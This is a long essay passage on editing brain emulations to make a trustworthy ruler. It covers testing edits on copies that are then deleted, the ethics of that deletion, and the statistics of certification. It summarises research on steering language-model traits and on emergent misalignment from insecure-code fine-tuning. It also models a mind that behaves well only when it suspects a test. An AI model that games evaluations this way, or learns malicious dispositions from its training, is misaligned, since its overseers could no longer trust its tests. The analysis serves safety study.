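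Editing an emulation would be more like giving the drugs than editing the genes, because it would change an adult brain that had grown up with the receptor. The emulation's makers should therefore expect a larger effect than the gene-edited voles suggest. If they removed a receptor because animals born without it seem fine, they could damage the emulation's attachments to other people. An emulation that kept learning could also gradually compensate for a helpful edit, and little of the effect might remain after thousands of subjective years. Much would depend on whether the model includes genes that can turn other genes up or down, which current brain models leave out.

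### Robust against what?

People mostly remain themselves despite losing neurons with age, getting infections and sleeping badly. Evolution had plenty of opportunity to favour brains that survive such things, but none to prepare them for an edit that instantly doubles the effect of one receptor throughout the brain. A person's resilience in ordinary life is therefore poor evidence that their emulation will tolerate editing.

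In Minnick's simulated fly, the damage depended heavily on which neurons were removed. When the team removed 20 per cent of the neurons at random, the fly still found an average of 2.5 of three odour sources. When they removed just the 1 per cent with the most synapses, it found none. Most of that loss occurred because the legs nearly stopped working, so the experiment shows fragility in walking rather than in anything like character. But an editor who targets the most influential neurons to get the largest effect will tend to choose the ones that do the most damage when something goes wrong.

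In their 2009 essay *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg suggest that anyone who wants to enhance a human trait should first ask why people have not already evolved that way if the change is such an improvement. They accept three kinds of answer. Conditions may have changed since the trait evolved, what is good for reproduction may differ from what we value, or evolution may have been unable to produce the change, for instance because it needs several mutations that are useless separately. If none of these applies, the existing trait probably has a benefit that the enhancer has missed.

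More concern for strangers passes the test easily, because natural selection favoured people who helped relatives and allies, while a ruler's subjects need concern that extends further. More self-control does reasonably well, since seizing food at once made more sense when it might be gone tomorrow. Weakening anger is harder to justify. Anger deters people from exploiting us, and a ruler with rivals still needs some deterrent, even if it no longer needs to display anger. The test helps the makers decide which traits are worth changing, but a good reason to want more concern for strangers doesn't make any particular edit safe.

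Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, warned about altering minds in his 2009 essay *Growing Up Is Hard*. He argued that the parts of the brain evolved to work together within the normal human range, so improving one part gives the others signals they never evolved to handle. In a companion essay, *Changing Emotions*, he considered what it would take to turn a man's mind into a woman's. He concluded that it would need a great deal of new brain circuitry, and asked what the new mind would make of memories the old one had formed. An emulation would have the same trouble with its memories if its makers gave it a new emotion, such as compassion for its enemies, because it would have formed its memories of them before it cared about them.

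Yudkowsky's warning is strongest for large increases, such as making an emulation much more empathetic than any human has ever been. It is less convincing for smaller changes, because people already differ widely in empathy and temper and most of them function well. Raising an emulation's self-control from average to high keeps it within the range that human brains can handle. This doesn't guarantee that the edit would work well, because the emulation would acquire its self-control suddenly, without a brain that had grown up with it.

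### Editing language models

Researchers can already edit the internals of language models, the artificial networks behind chatbots. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues prompted two models, with seven and eight billion parameters, to show a trait such as malice or flattery and then to avoid it. The difference in average internal activity between the two cases gave a direction in the network for that trait. Adding more of that direction while the model ran strengthened the trait, and subtracting it weakened it. When they trained models on new data, the distance a model moved along the direction correlated closely with how much of the trait it showed afterwards (0.76 to 0.97). Subtracting the direction after training also made the models worse at a general knowledge test, much like the side effects of the simulated drugs. Training on one behaviour can also change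 others. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues reported training GPT-4o, then a leading model, on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. It then gave malicious answers to about 20 per cent of a set of questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, while the original model gave none. When the examples included a harmless reason for the flaws, such as a lesson on security, the broad misconduct did not appear, so the model seems to have learned a general disposition from the intent the examples implied. The same could happen to an emulation trained to deceive enemies in war games. The comparison is limited, though, because a language model learns from text how many different characters write, and a slight push may be enough to switch it from one to another, whereas a person has one character that formed over decades in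 one body. Both teams also judged traits mostly by written answers, and neither showed that a model with less malice in its answers would use real power any better.

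## Could edits be tested on copies that are then deleted?

An emulation's makers could look for a good edit without understanding the brain. They could try thousands of edits on copies of the same person, see how each copy behaves and keep the best one. Nobody could do this with living people, and it may be the greatest practical advantage of working with software. But the makers would also create thousands of minds, probably damage most of them, and then delete them.

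### Shulman's procedure

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, described a search of this kind. He was mainly interested in how owners could make emulated workers more productive, but he expected similar methods to produce copies with motives that their owners could trust. Adapted to moral traits, the procedure has five steps:

1. Save the state of an emulation.
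2. Start many copies from that saved state.
3. Apply a different edit to each copy, for example one that imitates a drug, an operation or a genetic change.
4. Give the copies psychological tests, put them in staged situations and examine their software directly.
5. Use the best copy as the template for the next round, and delete the rest to free the hardware.

Shulman expected most of the altered copies to be cognitively impaired or mentally ill, and evidence from brain injuries supports this. He expected an occasional edit to help, but thought the search for such edits would be feasible only if operators could delete the failed copies and reuse their computing power.

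Shulman expected owners to keep the loyal copies. Loyalty is only as good as the person who commands it, so makers who want a decent ruler would have to score something else, and whether any test can measure decency is a separate problem. Hanson's reply, *Shulman On Superorgs*, warns that evolution and culture have long shaped people to fit into loyal teams, so pushing a mind further in that direction would probably weaken something else, such as mental agility. Selecting for generosity or patience could have similar side effects. If the makers score only one trait, they will tend to pick edits that improve it but weaken traits the tests leave out.

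### How many copies would it take?

Suppose the makers give each copy a score for its conduct. The scores vary, and the standard deviation measures how far a typical score is from the average. An edit that raises the average by 0.2 standard deviations would be worth having, but it is hard to notice, because an edited copy would outscore an unedited one only 56 per cent of the time. To detect the difference, the makers need a group of edited copies and a group of unedited ones, each of size

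n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here d is the effect size in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect. When d is 0.2, n is about 390, so testing each edit takes about 780 copies.

Testing 1,000 edits would use 780,000 copies, and the best-scoring edit might still have won by luck. If the makers tried 1,000 worthless edits on one copy each, the best copy would score about 3.2 standard deviations above the average by chance. Larger groups reduce this error but don't remove it. With 390 copies in each group, the best of 1,000 worthless edits would still seem to raise the score by about 0.23 standard deviations, more than the real effect the makers hoped to find. After ten such rounds, each building on the last winner, they would believe they had raised the trait by 2.3 standard deviations when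 they hadn't raised it at all, and the ten edits might have damaged something the makers weren't measuring.

The remedy is to test the winners again on new copies. Suppose ten of the 1,000 edits really raise the score by 0.2 standard deviations and the other 990 leave it unchanged. The table shows how many edits of each kind would, on average, score significantly higher than the unedited copies.

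| Stage | Worthless edits remaining | Helpful edits remaining | Copies used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 990 | 10 | 0 |
| After the first test | 25 | 8 | 780,000 |
| After a retest on new copies | 1 | 6 | 26,000 |

Three quarters of the edits that pass the first test are worthless, but most of those that also pass the retest are real improvements. The retest needs only about a thirtieth as many copies as the first test.

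These figures hold only if copies of the same person get different scores. Two copies that start from the same saved state and receive the same inputs and random numbers will do exactly the same thing, so the makers would learn no more from 390 such runs than from one. The makers would have to vary something, such as the people each copy meets or the random noise in its neurons.

This control over conditions could also reduce the number of copies needed. If an edited copy and an unedited one go through the same situation, most chance events affect both alike. If the two scores in each pair had a correlation of 0.9, about 40 pairs could replace 780 unpaired copies. The actual reduction would probably be smaller, because the edited copy would soon make different choices and end up in a different situation.

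The first emulations may be too expensive for large tests. With 40 copies in each group and no pairing, the makers could reliably detect only effects of about 0.6 standard deviations or more. They would miss most modest improvements and, more worryingly, most modest harms.

### What works on one person

Shulman expected some successful edits to depend on peculiarities of the person tested, and others to work on unrelated emulations too. A trial on 780 copies of one woman would measure an edit's effect on her precisely, but wouldn't show how it affects anyone else. If an edit raised people's scores by 0.2 standard deviations on average, but its effect varied between people with a standard deviation of 0.3, it would lower the scores of about a quarter of them. A trial on even a million copies of one person wouldn't reveal this.

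This matters less for a ruler than for a medicine, since the edit only has to work on the mind that will hold power. But the makers couldn't rely on results from other people, so they would have to test copies of each candidate. They would also have to apply the edit to the same saved state they had tested. An emulation that has lived for another five years may respond differently, and it would lose those years if the makers went back to the saved state.

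### Is deleting a copy killing someone?

If emulations have no feelings or interests, deleting test copies is no worse than deleting any other file, but nobody knows whether they have any. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) proposes, as a precaution, assuming that an emulation may have the same mental properties as the brain it copies and treating it accordingly.

BioEdge quotes him on an awkward consequence of this rule. If doctors may not switch off a human patient, operators may not switch off an emulation in the same condition. The world could then fill up with emulated "patients" who use a lot of resources and have no realistic chance of a cure. Shulman's procedure would produce them very quickly. The search above edits 390,000 copies, so if most edits cause impairment, a single round would create more than 195,000 patients.

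Unlike human patients, these copies would have a healthy version of themselves in storage. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg explains that death is bad because it may involve suffering and because it irreversibly stops a person's experience and identity. An emulation destroyed and then restored from a backup would lose only its memories since the backup, and he thinks this "partial death" does not seem as bad. Shulman mentions a similar view, that deleting a copy and replacing it with one saved the night before is no worse than waking up with no memory of a wild party. Whether the person survives in either case depends on what makes someone the same person over time, which philosophers dispute.

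The comparison with a forgotten night fits unedited copies much better than edited ones. Someone who forgets a party wakes up with the same character as before, but when operators delete an edited copy, the version that survives lacks the edit. If the edit had made the copy gentler and it had lived that way for a year, deleting it would end a person with a distinct character and a year of memories.

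In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2013) objects to any irreversible destruction of knowledge, thoughts or perspectives, except possibly by their owner, because of what the rest of the world loses. On this view, deleting the last copy of an emulated person would be murder. If another copy exists, operators can restore the one they deleted, so the deletion is at worst like damage to property.

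On this view, the makers could delete almost any test copy, provided they kept the saved state and a record of each edit. But the view leaves out the copy's own interest in continuing to exist. A copy that begs its operators not to delete it probably cares about its own survival rather than society's store of knowledge. A backup also doesn't help with pain, because restoring a copy doesn't undo what it felt.

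### Do identical copies count separately?

In *Replication Ethics* (2019), the physicist Adrian Kent asks whether it is better to give someone the same good life many times than to give it once. In his main example, Alice is 21 and dying of a disease that has spared her brain. Scientists can scan it and emulate the rest of her life on a computer cut off from the world. They can run exactly the same life many times, or emulate many different people once each. According to "replication futility", repeating Alice's life adds nothing. According to "replication inferiority", it adds something, but less than emulating different people would. Kent finds it hard to escape the feeling that a billion identical Alices would be worth less than a billion different individuals.

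Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, tentatively take the opposite view, that two runs of the same program produce twice as much experience as one. The disagreement matters for test copies because, if repetition adds no experience, hurting a thousand identical copies is no worse than hurting one.

There are two ways to defend that conclusion. Perhaps only one set of experiences exists, however many computers run the program, or perhaps there are a thousand sets and the repeats don't matter. Kent treats both as consistent positions about good lives, but it is hard to believe that repeats of pain don't matter, because if a thousand subjects are suffering, each has the same reason to want it to stop. So the conclusion depends on there being only one subject. Kent supports that idea by pointing out that it is hard to draw a sharp line between one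 run and several, since one could imagine splitting every wire in a computer lengthwise and calling the halves two runs. The puzzle is real, but it is a weak reason to risk hurting a thousand people.

Even if the excuse works, it covers few of the copies the makers need, because the copies that teach them something are mostly ones whose suffering counts separately. Identical runs give identical results, so the makers would have no reason to do them. Kent does extend his argument to nearly identical lives, such as two that differ only in the shade of one pixel, and some of the unedited copies might be that similar, especially in short tests. But if one edit makes a copy paranoid and another makes a copy despair, two different people are suffering in different ways.

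### The copies that go wrong

The philosophers Adam Bradley and Bradford Saad (2025) think that making a mind safe can conflict with treating it well. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, they imagine Emma, a mind that a company builds from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. Its staff repeatedly trick her into thinking she has escaped, to see what she will do. When she chooses badly, they erase her memory, adjust her parameters and test her again. They put her through betrayal and bereavement to check that her values survive. Before the company releases her without restrictions, her copies spend about ten billion subjective years in tests. Bradley and Saad count ten kinds of wrong in this story, including destroying copies, causing them to suffer and deceiving them. They don't claim an ethical method is impossible, but conclude that people should delay creating such minds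 until they have dealt with these problems.

Some of this harm comes from the purpose of the tests. Makers who want to know how a ruler would react to humiliation have to humiliate a copy. They also have to deceive it, since a copy that knows it is being tested may behave well only for that reason.

The makers might call this self-defence, because a powerful emulation could be dangerous. Bradley and Saad reply that a copy in a laboratory poses no immediate threat, and that the makers themselves created the danger. Giving the successful copy a wonderful life wouldn't make up for the misery of the others, just as a gift to a stranger doesn't make up for stealing from a friend.

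A stronger defence is that the tests are the lesser evil. If an untested ruler might harm millions of people, hurting thousands of copies could be justified. Bradley and Saad are sceptical, since people have committed many atrocities against outsiders for the sake of their own group. They add that every company can say less scrupulous rivals will otherwise get there first, and that the race becomes real because everyone expects it. The danger from an untested ruler also exists only if somebody gives an emulation power that others can't take back, so makers who are free not to do that can't use the danger to justify the tests. The defence has more force if a rival is about to give an emulation such power anyway.

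Doubt about whether emulations are conscious doesn't remove the problem. Bradley and Saad think one can reasonably put the chance that a mind like Emma has morally important interests at 50 per cent or more, but can't reasonably put the chance that her interests matter as much as a person's below 1 per cent. Even at 1 per cent, deleting 780,000 copies would on average be like killing 7,800 people, though the actual odds would be a 99 per cent chance of killing nobody and a 1 per cent chance of killing 780,000.

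Shulman's later work with Bostrom also counts against the procedure he described in 2010. They hold that people should try not to create a mind that is likely to be miserable, even if it would approve of its own creation. They also name "frequent killing and replacement" as one reason why current methods of training AI would be extremely unethical if used on humans. This is compatible with Shulman's 2010 work, which described what competition would reward and did not argue that the deletions were ethical.

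The philosopher Thomas Metzinger would go further, proposing a global ban, initially until 2050, on all research that risks creating artificial suffering, according to the summary *The problem of artificial suffering*. A ban would prevent the worst of these experiments, but, as Bostrom feared, work on making emulations smarter might continue. To avoid this, a ban on testing would have to come with a ban on giving power to untested emulations.

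### Consent in advance

Hanson points out that copies could agree to the terms of their lives, including when they will end, before they are created. A person about to be copied could similarly agree to the edits, the deception and the deletion. Whether people can consent for their copies is a separate question, but testing edits raises two extra difficulties.

The edited copy may no longer accept the terms. Bradley and Saad note that when a mind is changing drastically, its consent at one point doesn't guarantee its consent later. An edit that made a copy more anxious, or more attached to life, could easily leave a willing volunteer terrified and held against its will. Bostrom and Shulman also consider informed consent an unreliable safeguard, particularly if the makers have engineered it or if one unusually compliant person makes enormous numbers of copies of themselves.

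The other difficulty is that people willing to let operators delete their copies by the hundred thousand may not be the best rulers. Shulman imagines a war between a country of ordinary, self-concerned people and one of emulations that will sacrifice themselves for their group. A surprise attack would destroy the enemy, but retaliation would kill 90 per cent of the attacker's population. While ordinary people would see this as a disaster, the emulations would see it as no worse than their daily deletions, since the group could soon replace its members. By accepting only volunteers who are relaxed about deletion, the makers might be selecting for this attitude. A ruler can place little value on its own copies and still care about its subjects, but the makers should check that it does.

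### Short runs

If a copy runs for only an hour, deleting it erases only an hour's memories, and operators can stop it at the first sign of distress. But a short life doesn't make a copy's pain matter less. Running the 780,000 copies for an hour each also adds up to 89 years of experience, and a month each would be 65,000 years.

Short runs can miss the effects that matter most in a ruler, because a brain may take weeks to adjust to a drug and perhaps years to compensate for an edit. The makers would need long runs for the few edits that passed the retest. The copies in these runs would have the most to lose from deletion, but seven edits with 40 pairs each would require only 560 copies, and the makers could reasonably promise to keep them all running.

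### Archiving instead of deleting

Bostrom and Shulman recommend that developers of today's most advanced AI systems store the full final state of each system they switch off, so that somebody could revive it later and give it a better existence. They suggest that spending about 0.1 per cent of a system's running costs on this may be reasonable. Storing an injured test copy would be something like keeping a patient in a coma in the hope that doctors will one day learn how to repair the damage.

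If storing everything costs too much, they propose keeping enough information to recreate the final state exactly. For a test copy, this could be the saved state, the edit, the inputs and the random numbers, which would take up very little space. But a computer would have to run the whole test again to recreate the copy. If the copy suffered the first time, it would suffer again. If two runs contain twice as much experience as one, recreating the copy would double the harm. The makers should therefore pay to store the final states of at least the copies that suffered.

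Bradley and Saad doubt that archiving solves much. Nobody has a good rule for when to make a backup, or a way to stop people from destroying it later. A copy that nobody ever restarts is no better off than a deleted one. The archive would also contain copies that had become cruel or reckless, and a thief could start them.

The makers could instead reverse the edit in the running copy and let it continue. It would keep its memories of the test, and perhaps some bad habits from its time with the edit, but nobody would have ended its life. This would be practical only for small numbers of copies.

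### Simulating only parts of a brain

The makers could also test edits on pieces of a brain before using a whole one. They might simulate only the circuit they want to change, check that the edit makes it fire as intended, and discard any edit that causes something like a seizure. If this eliminated 900 of the 1,000 edits, the first test on whole minds would need 78,000 copies instead of 780,000.

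A small piece of brain is less likely to suffer than a whole one. Bostrom and Shulman think that a significant degree of consciousness requires a lot of computation and complexity, though they admit that many theories, read literally, imply that extremely simple systems could be conscious to some degree. But testing an edit on an isolated circuit gives the makers no conduct to judge. An edit's effect may also change once the rest of the brain is active, as happened with the simulated fly's steering neuron.

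Bradley and Saad argue that removing the parts of a brain that produce pain would probably impair the mind's ability to function. It would also make a copy a poor subject for tests of kindness. Citalopram has a similar effect on people's reluctance to hurt themselves and their reluctance to hurt others, which suggests that the two share some mechanisms. A copy that couldn't feel pain might therefore treat other people's pain quite differently from the ruler it stood in for.

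With these precautions, some testing could be acceptable. The makers could screen small edits on parts of a brain, try the edits that pass on a few dozen pairs of copies of a well-informed volunteer, stop at any sign of distress and keep the long-running copies alive. They would find fewer improvements than a blind search through thousands of edits might. But Shulman himself expected such a search to leave most of the altered copies impaired or ill, so it would be indefensible unless its operators were almost certain that emulations feel nothing.

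## How could anyone certify that an edited mind is good enough?

Certifying an emulation means deciding, based on stated tests, that it is safe enough to hold a stated amount of power. A trial on copies can show that an edit raised a test score, but the certifier also has to know whether that score predicts what the emulation will do once it has power, and how much misconduct the tests could have missed.

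### Is there a stable trait to measure?

In the 1920s Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to lie, cheat and steal when they thought nobody would find out. In one test, children marked their own papers from an answer key after the researchers had secretly copied the originals. In 1928 Hartshorne and May reported that a child who cheated in one situation was only slightly more likely than others to cheat in a different one. They concluded that honesty was mostly a set of separate habits.

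Later studies found much the same. William Fleeson's *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* (2004) describes a 1968 review by the psychologist Walter Mischel, in which correlations between behaviour in one situation and behaviour in another never exceeded about 0.3 to 0.4. Findings like these led some philosophers to situationism, the view that circumstances shape conduct far more than character does. Doris's *Lack of Character* (2002) calls the belief that character "decides the moral texture of a life" deeply problematic.

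The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) describes the experiments situationists most like to cite. In one, people heard a crash and a woman's cries of pain from the next room. Seventy per cent of those who were alone tried to help, but only 7 per cent of those sitting with a stranger who ignored the noise did. In one of Stanley Milgram's experiments, 65 per cent of people gave someone what they thought was a lethal electric shock because a man in authority told them to. If emulations are like this, how decently one rules might depend on the people around it.

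Some of this evidence looks weaker now. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, other researchers had trouble repeating a famous experiment in which finding a coin made people far more helpful. In a study of 219 street disturbances filmed by security cameras, at least one bystander stepped in 91 per cent of the time, though on average fewer than four of about 16 bystanders did. Doris accepts that people behave predictably in similar situations. He doubts only that someone honest in one kind of situation will be honest in very different ones.

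Thielmann, Hilbig and colleagues tested the claim about similar situations by giving 1,916 people three chances each to cheat for a reward, up to three years apart, in games where nobody could prove that an individual had lied. Boing Boing's *Study shows cheaters gonna cheat* (2025) quotes their conclusion that there is "notable consistency in dishonest behavior". The games resembled each other, so Doris could accept the result. It supports certifying an emulation for a narrow job that closely resembles its tests, but it doesn't show that someone who reports dice rolls honestly would refuse to rig an election.

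The best reply to situationism is that single acts are the wrong thing to measure. In the studies Fleeson describes, people carried small computers for weeks and rated several times a day how talkative, friendly or careful they were being. The same person's ratings varied widely from hour to hour, by more than people's averages differed from each other. But a person's average for one week correlated at about 0.9 with their average for another. The gain from averaging follows a standard formula:

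R = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

If two single acts correlate at 0.2, the averages of two sets of nine acts correlate at 0.69, and the averages of two sets of 36 acts correlate at 0.9. A certifier could therefore measure an emulation's average conduct accurately. But even a perfectly measured average would correlate with the next single act at only 0.45, the square root of 0.2, which matters because a ruler can do enormous harm in a single act.

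People's average behavior may also be stable partly because their circumstances are. Fleeson and Law (2015), in *Trait Enactments as Density Distributions*, tried to separate the effect of personality from that of steady circumstances. An emulation's circumstances would change when it moved from a laboratory into government, which is also when its character would matter most.

### What a good average can hide

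A person's average kindness may predict well how often they commit atrocities, even though it predicts any single ordinary act poorly. Suppose every act gets a score for kindness, the scores across all people follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and any two acts by the same person correlate at 0.2. Suppose also that an act is an atrocity if it scores at least 4 below the overall average. Someone of average kindness would then commit one atrocity in about 260,000 acts, and someone kinder than 98 per cent of people would commit one in about 45 million.

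The spread of a person's acts matters as much as the average, and Fleeson reports that some people are reliably more variable than others. If an edit left the kind person's average alone but widened the spread of her acts by a quarter, about one in 170,000 of her acts would be an atrocity, making her more dangerous than the average person. Certifiers should therefore measure how much an edited emulation's conduct varies. They should also be wary of assuming that conduct follows a bell curve, because a fault in one circuit might cause a rare atrocity without affecting ordinary conduct.

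### Questionnaires, games and checklists

Psychologists' usual measure of honesty is a questionnaire. The trait of "honesty-humility" covers sincerity, fairness, modesty and a lack of greed, and people rate themselves on it. Heck, Thielmann and colleagues (2018), in *Who lies?*, compared these ratings with real cheating in 16 studies and 5,002 responses. Most of the studies asked people to toss a coin or roll a die in private and paid them if they reported a win. The researchers couldn't tell who had lied, but they could estimate how many had:

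P = d + (1 − d)·p

Here p is the chance of winning, P is the share of people who claim to have won and d is the share who would claim a win regardless. In two of the studies the chance of winning was 25 per cent and the prize was €5. In one, 50 per cent claimed a win, so d is 33 per cent, while in the other 26.3 per cent did, so d is about 2 per cent. A certifier who used this game would need to know why the results differed so much before trusting a good score.

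Across all the studies, each extra unit of honesty-humility multiplied the odds of cheating by 0.53. If a third of people with average scores would cheat, so would 21 per cent of those one unit above average and 12 per cent of those two units above. That is a strong relationship by the standards of personality research, but there is still a real chance that someone with a very high score will cheat, even over €5.

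An edited emulation may be as wrong about itself as some of the wounded veterans were, so certifiers could also ask the original's friends and relatives to rate the copy. But few of these friends and relatives would have seen the original with much power over anyone.

Economic games measure conduct directly, but only in small decisions. Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet (2020) combined studies of how personality relates to generosity and cooperation in these games. Average correlations ranged from −0.18 to 0.26 across traits, and the traits that mattered were mostly related to exploiting other people.

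Employers use integrity tests, which ask about attitudes to theft and rule-breaking or about related traits. Researchers can usually compare scores with later performance only for the applicants who were hired, so they adjust the correlations upwards. *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that earlier reviews had adjusted too much and that selection tests predict performance considerably less well than people had thought. According to Master HR's *New study providing updated validity estimates*, the correlation for integrity tests fell from 0.41 to 0.31, with a standard deviation of 0.20 between settings. If the correlations follow a bell curve, people with higher scores would tend to perform worse in about one setting in 17. These correlations are also with job performance rather than with theft.

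Trained assessors often evaluate offenders with the Psychopathy Checklist, developed by the Canadian psychologist Robert Hare. They interview the person, read their records and score 20 items, such as lack of remorse, for a maximum of 40 points. High scorers reoffend more often than others. But researchers developed the checklist mainly with prisoners, and some items concern criminal history. A law-abiding original would probably score low whatever their other faults, so the checklist is more useful for rejecting a candidate than for certifying one.

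The table converts each correlation into the chance that, of two people, the one with the higher test score will also do better on the outcome, assuming scores and outcomes follow bell curves. A test with no predictive value would give 50 per cent.

| Measure | Outcome | Correlation | Chance that the better scorer does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality questionnaires (strongest trait) | Generosity and cooperation in games | 0.26 | 58% |
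| Integrity tests | Job performance | 0.31 | 60% |
| Behaviour in one situation | Behaviour in a different one | 0.4 at most | 63% |
| Structured job interviews | Job performance | 0.42 | 64% |
| A week's average behaviour | Another week's average | 0.9 | 86% |

An employer who hires thousands of people gains a good deal from a 60 per cent chance of picking the better applicant each time, but the same odds are less useful to makers who appoint one ruler, because they choose only once.

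### What a saved state adds

Salamon and Shulman both pointed out the advantage of being able to restart an emulation from a saved state, so that, unlike a human candidate, it can take the same test for the first time as often as its makers like. But variety in testing matters more than repetition, and a study of personality shows how much more.

*Understanding the P×S Aspect of Within-Person Variation* describes research on Dutch students that divided the differences in their behaviour into parts. Lasting differences between people accounted for about 20 per cent and differences between situations for about 12 per cent. Another 20 per cent came from people reacting to the same situation in their own ways, as when one person is pleasant in a quarrel and unpleasant in a game, and another is the reverse. That leaves 48 per cent for chance and everything else. If candidates face the same k situations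 and run through each one m times, the share of the differences in their average scores that reflects lasting character is

0.20 / (0.20 + 0.20/k + 0.48/(k·m))

One run in one situation gives 23 per cent. A million runs in that situation give only 50 per cent, because they measure, very exactly, only how each candidate reacts to that situation. One run in each of 20 different situations gives 85 per cent. Makers with a saved state would do much better to write new tests than to repeat their favourite one thousands of times, as they will be tempted to do.

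The overseers could also look inside the running mind. They could record its simulated neurons while it told lies and truths agreed in advance, and train software to tell them apart. Suppose the software caught 99 per cent of lies and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of true statements, which would be remarkable. If one statement in 1,000 was a lie, about ten of every 11 alarms would still be false, and the overseers might soon start ignoring them. The software would also miss false statements that the emulation sincerely believed. Software trained before the edit would need retraining, since the edit might change how the brain represents a lie.

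### A mind that suspects a test

People who think someone is watching usually behave better, often without planning to. This happens even in the anonymous games. Heck and colleagues cite evidence that people cheat more when a real win is more likely, probably because claiming a win then looks less suspicious. In the small study *Lying in children as a function of adult monitoring*, 11 of 13 children were completely honest about which snacks they had chosen, whether or not they had a history of frequent lying. They may have been responding to cues in the setting.

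An emulation would have better reasons for suspicion than a child, since it would know that its makers can stage whole worlds. Suppose it would gain G by abusing its power and lose L if it abused its power during a test. If it puts the chance of a test at p and cares only about these outcomes, it will behave well as long as

p > G / (G + L)

Suppose a selfish emulation gains G by misbehaving when its situation is real and loses L by misbehaving in a test. If G is 10 and L is 100, it will behave well whenever it sees at least about a 9 per cent chance that it is being tested. In the laboratory it will nearly always suspect that much, so it would pass, and its makers would have certified only its caution. If real power raises G to 1,000, it will behave well only if it is at least 91 per cent sure that its office is a fake.

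The makers could try to keep a ruler permanently unsure whether its power was real. That might restrain it for a while, but a clever emulation could look for evidence, for instance by checking whether its orders had effects too complicated to fake. A ruler who believed its subjects were probably simulated might also care less about hurting them.

### No failures in 3,000 trials

Suppose an edited emulation goes through 3,000 staged temptations and never once abuses its position. If its true failure rate is q, the chance of a clean run in n independent trials is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives

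q ≈ 3 / n

If the emulation completes 3,000 trials without a breach, its makers can be 95 per cent confident that it fails no more than 0.1 per cent of the time. A failure rate of 0.1 per cent would still mean about ten breaches in 10,000 comparable decisions.

| Trials without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Breaches that rate would cause in 10,000 decisions | Simulated time at an hour per trial |
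|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100 | 12 days |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 4 months |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 | 3.4 years |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 0.01 | 342 years |

If the public will accept only a 1 per cent chance of even one breach, the makers need about 300 trials for every decision the emulation will make in office. A mind working at human speed and making one decision an hour would take 14 months to make 10,000 decisions. An emulation running a thousand times faster would take ten hours, and a thousand copies of it would take 36 seconds. A certified failure rate therefore means little unless the certificate also limits the total number of decisions the emulation and its copies may make.

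The trials also have to be independent. If the 3,000 trials consist of 30 scenarios with 100 small variations each, and the emulation's conduct depends mostly on the scenario, the makers have effectively run only 30 trials. The emulation could still fail in nearly 10 per cent of all scenarios. In office, a thousand copies facing the same crisis would also tend to make the same mistake.

An edited mind can also pass every trial by luck. If the makers tested 20 edited versions, each with a failure rate of 0.1 per cent, the chance that at least one would pass all 3,000 trials is 64 per cent. A certifier should therefore ask how many versions failed before this one, and run trials that the makers have never seen.

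Looking inside the emulation could make each trial more informative. In the worked example of the "brake" neuron, a brake that fires 45 times a second and one that barely fires both prevent the outburst, so counting failures would not distinguish them. Someone reading the neuron's voltage would see that the second was a near miss. Engineers similarly measure how far a bridge bends instead of waiting for it to fall. But this works only if the makers know which neurons hold the emulation back, and nobody knows that for most moral traits.

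### Trials without real power

The 3/n rule applies only to decisions like those in the trials. If an emulation knows that it can't seize anything, 3 million trials without misconduct don't show what it would do when it could. Most students in the Swiss experiments named the fair choice in advance, but many chose differently once they could profit. Running more trials of the same kind wouldn't help, because they don't measure how much worse the emulation would behave with power.

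The makers could make their tests more realistic by using an emulation that already holds a little power, such as control of one hospital's budget. They could save its state in the middle of a working day and start copies that continue the same job in a simulated hospital. Each copy would remember months of real authority and have little reason to suspect that anything had changed. This seems the most promising use of saved states in certification, though it involves deceiving the copies and requires a very convincing simulation. It also tests the emulation only at the level of power it has already held, so each time the makers grant it more, its first decisions with that power will be untested.

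### How long does a certificate last?

An emulation that learns in office gradually becomes different from the one the makers tested. People's cheating stayed fairly consistent over three years, but an emulation running a thousand times faster than a brain would live through three years in about 26 hours. After two months it would have lived longer than any human, and there is no evidence about how honesty holds up after that.

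If an edited mind gets worse, it will most likely do so slowly. The psychologist Albert Bandura argued that people who break their own standards reproach themselves a little less each time, so their offences can grow until they do, with little distress, things they once found unthinkable. A ruler that nobody else reproaches would have only its own self-reproach to prevent this. *When Dishonesty Becomes the Default* (2025) describes Bandura's idea but says that researchers have rarely studied such escalation in moral conduct.

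Suppose the makers certify an emulation with a failure rate one-tenth of the highest they would accept, and the rate then grows by 10 per cent for every year the emulation experiences. It will reach the limit after about 24 years of experience, which takes about nine days if the emulation runs at a thousand times human speed. If the rate grows by only 1 per cent a year, it will reach the limit in about 12 weeks at the same speed. Nobody knows the real growth rate for any mind, so a certificate should expire after a stated amount of the emulation's own time, however well it seems to be doing.

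### Resetting to the certified state

Shulman proposed preventing drift altogether by running each copy for a short time, then deleting it and starting a fresh one from the same saved state. He imagined police forces and bureaucracies of such copies, perhaps one for every other resident. They could enforce a liberal democratic constitution for as long as the computers ran, but he warned that they could equally maintain an "appalling and permanent totalitarianism".

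Resetting ends the old copies and loses whatever they learned. If a new copy needs 100 hours to read what its predecessors did and then works for 1,000, it spends 9 per cent of its life catching up. If the records grow tenfold, it spends half. Shulman suggested that copies could take in what they need for a task and then be saved again, but that new saved state isn't the one the makers tested. The records can also pass on drift. A copy that had become vindictive could write a handover note that makes its enemies look dangerous, and every later copy would start from that note.

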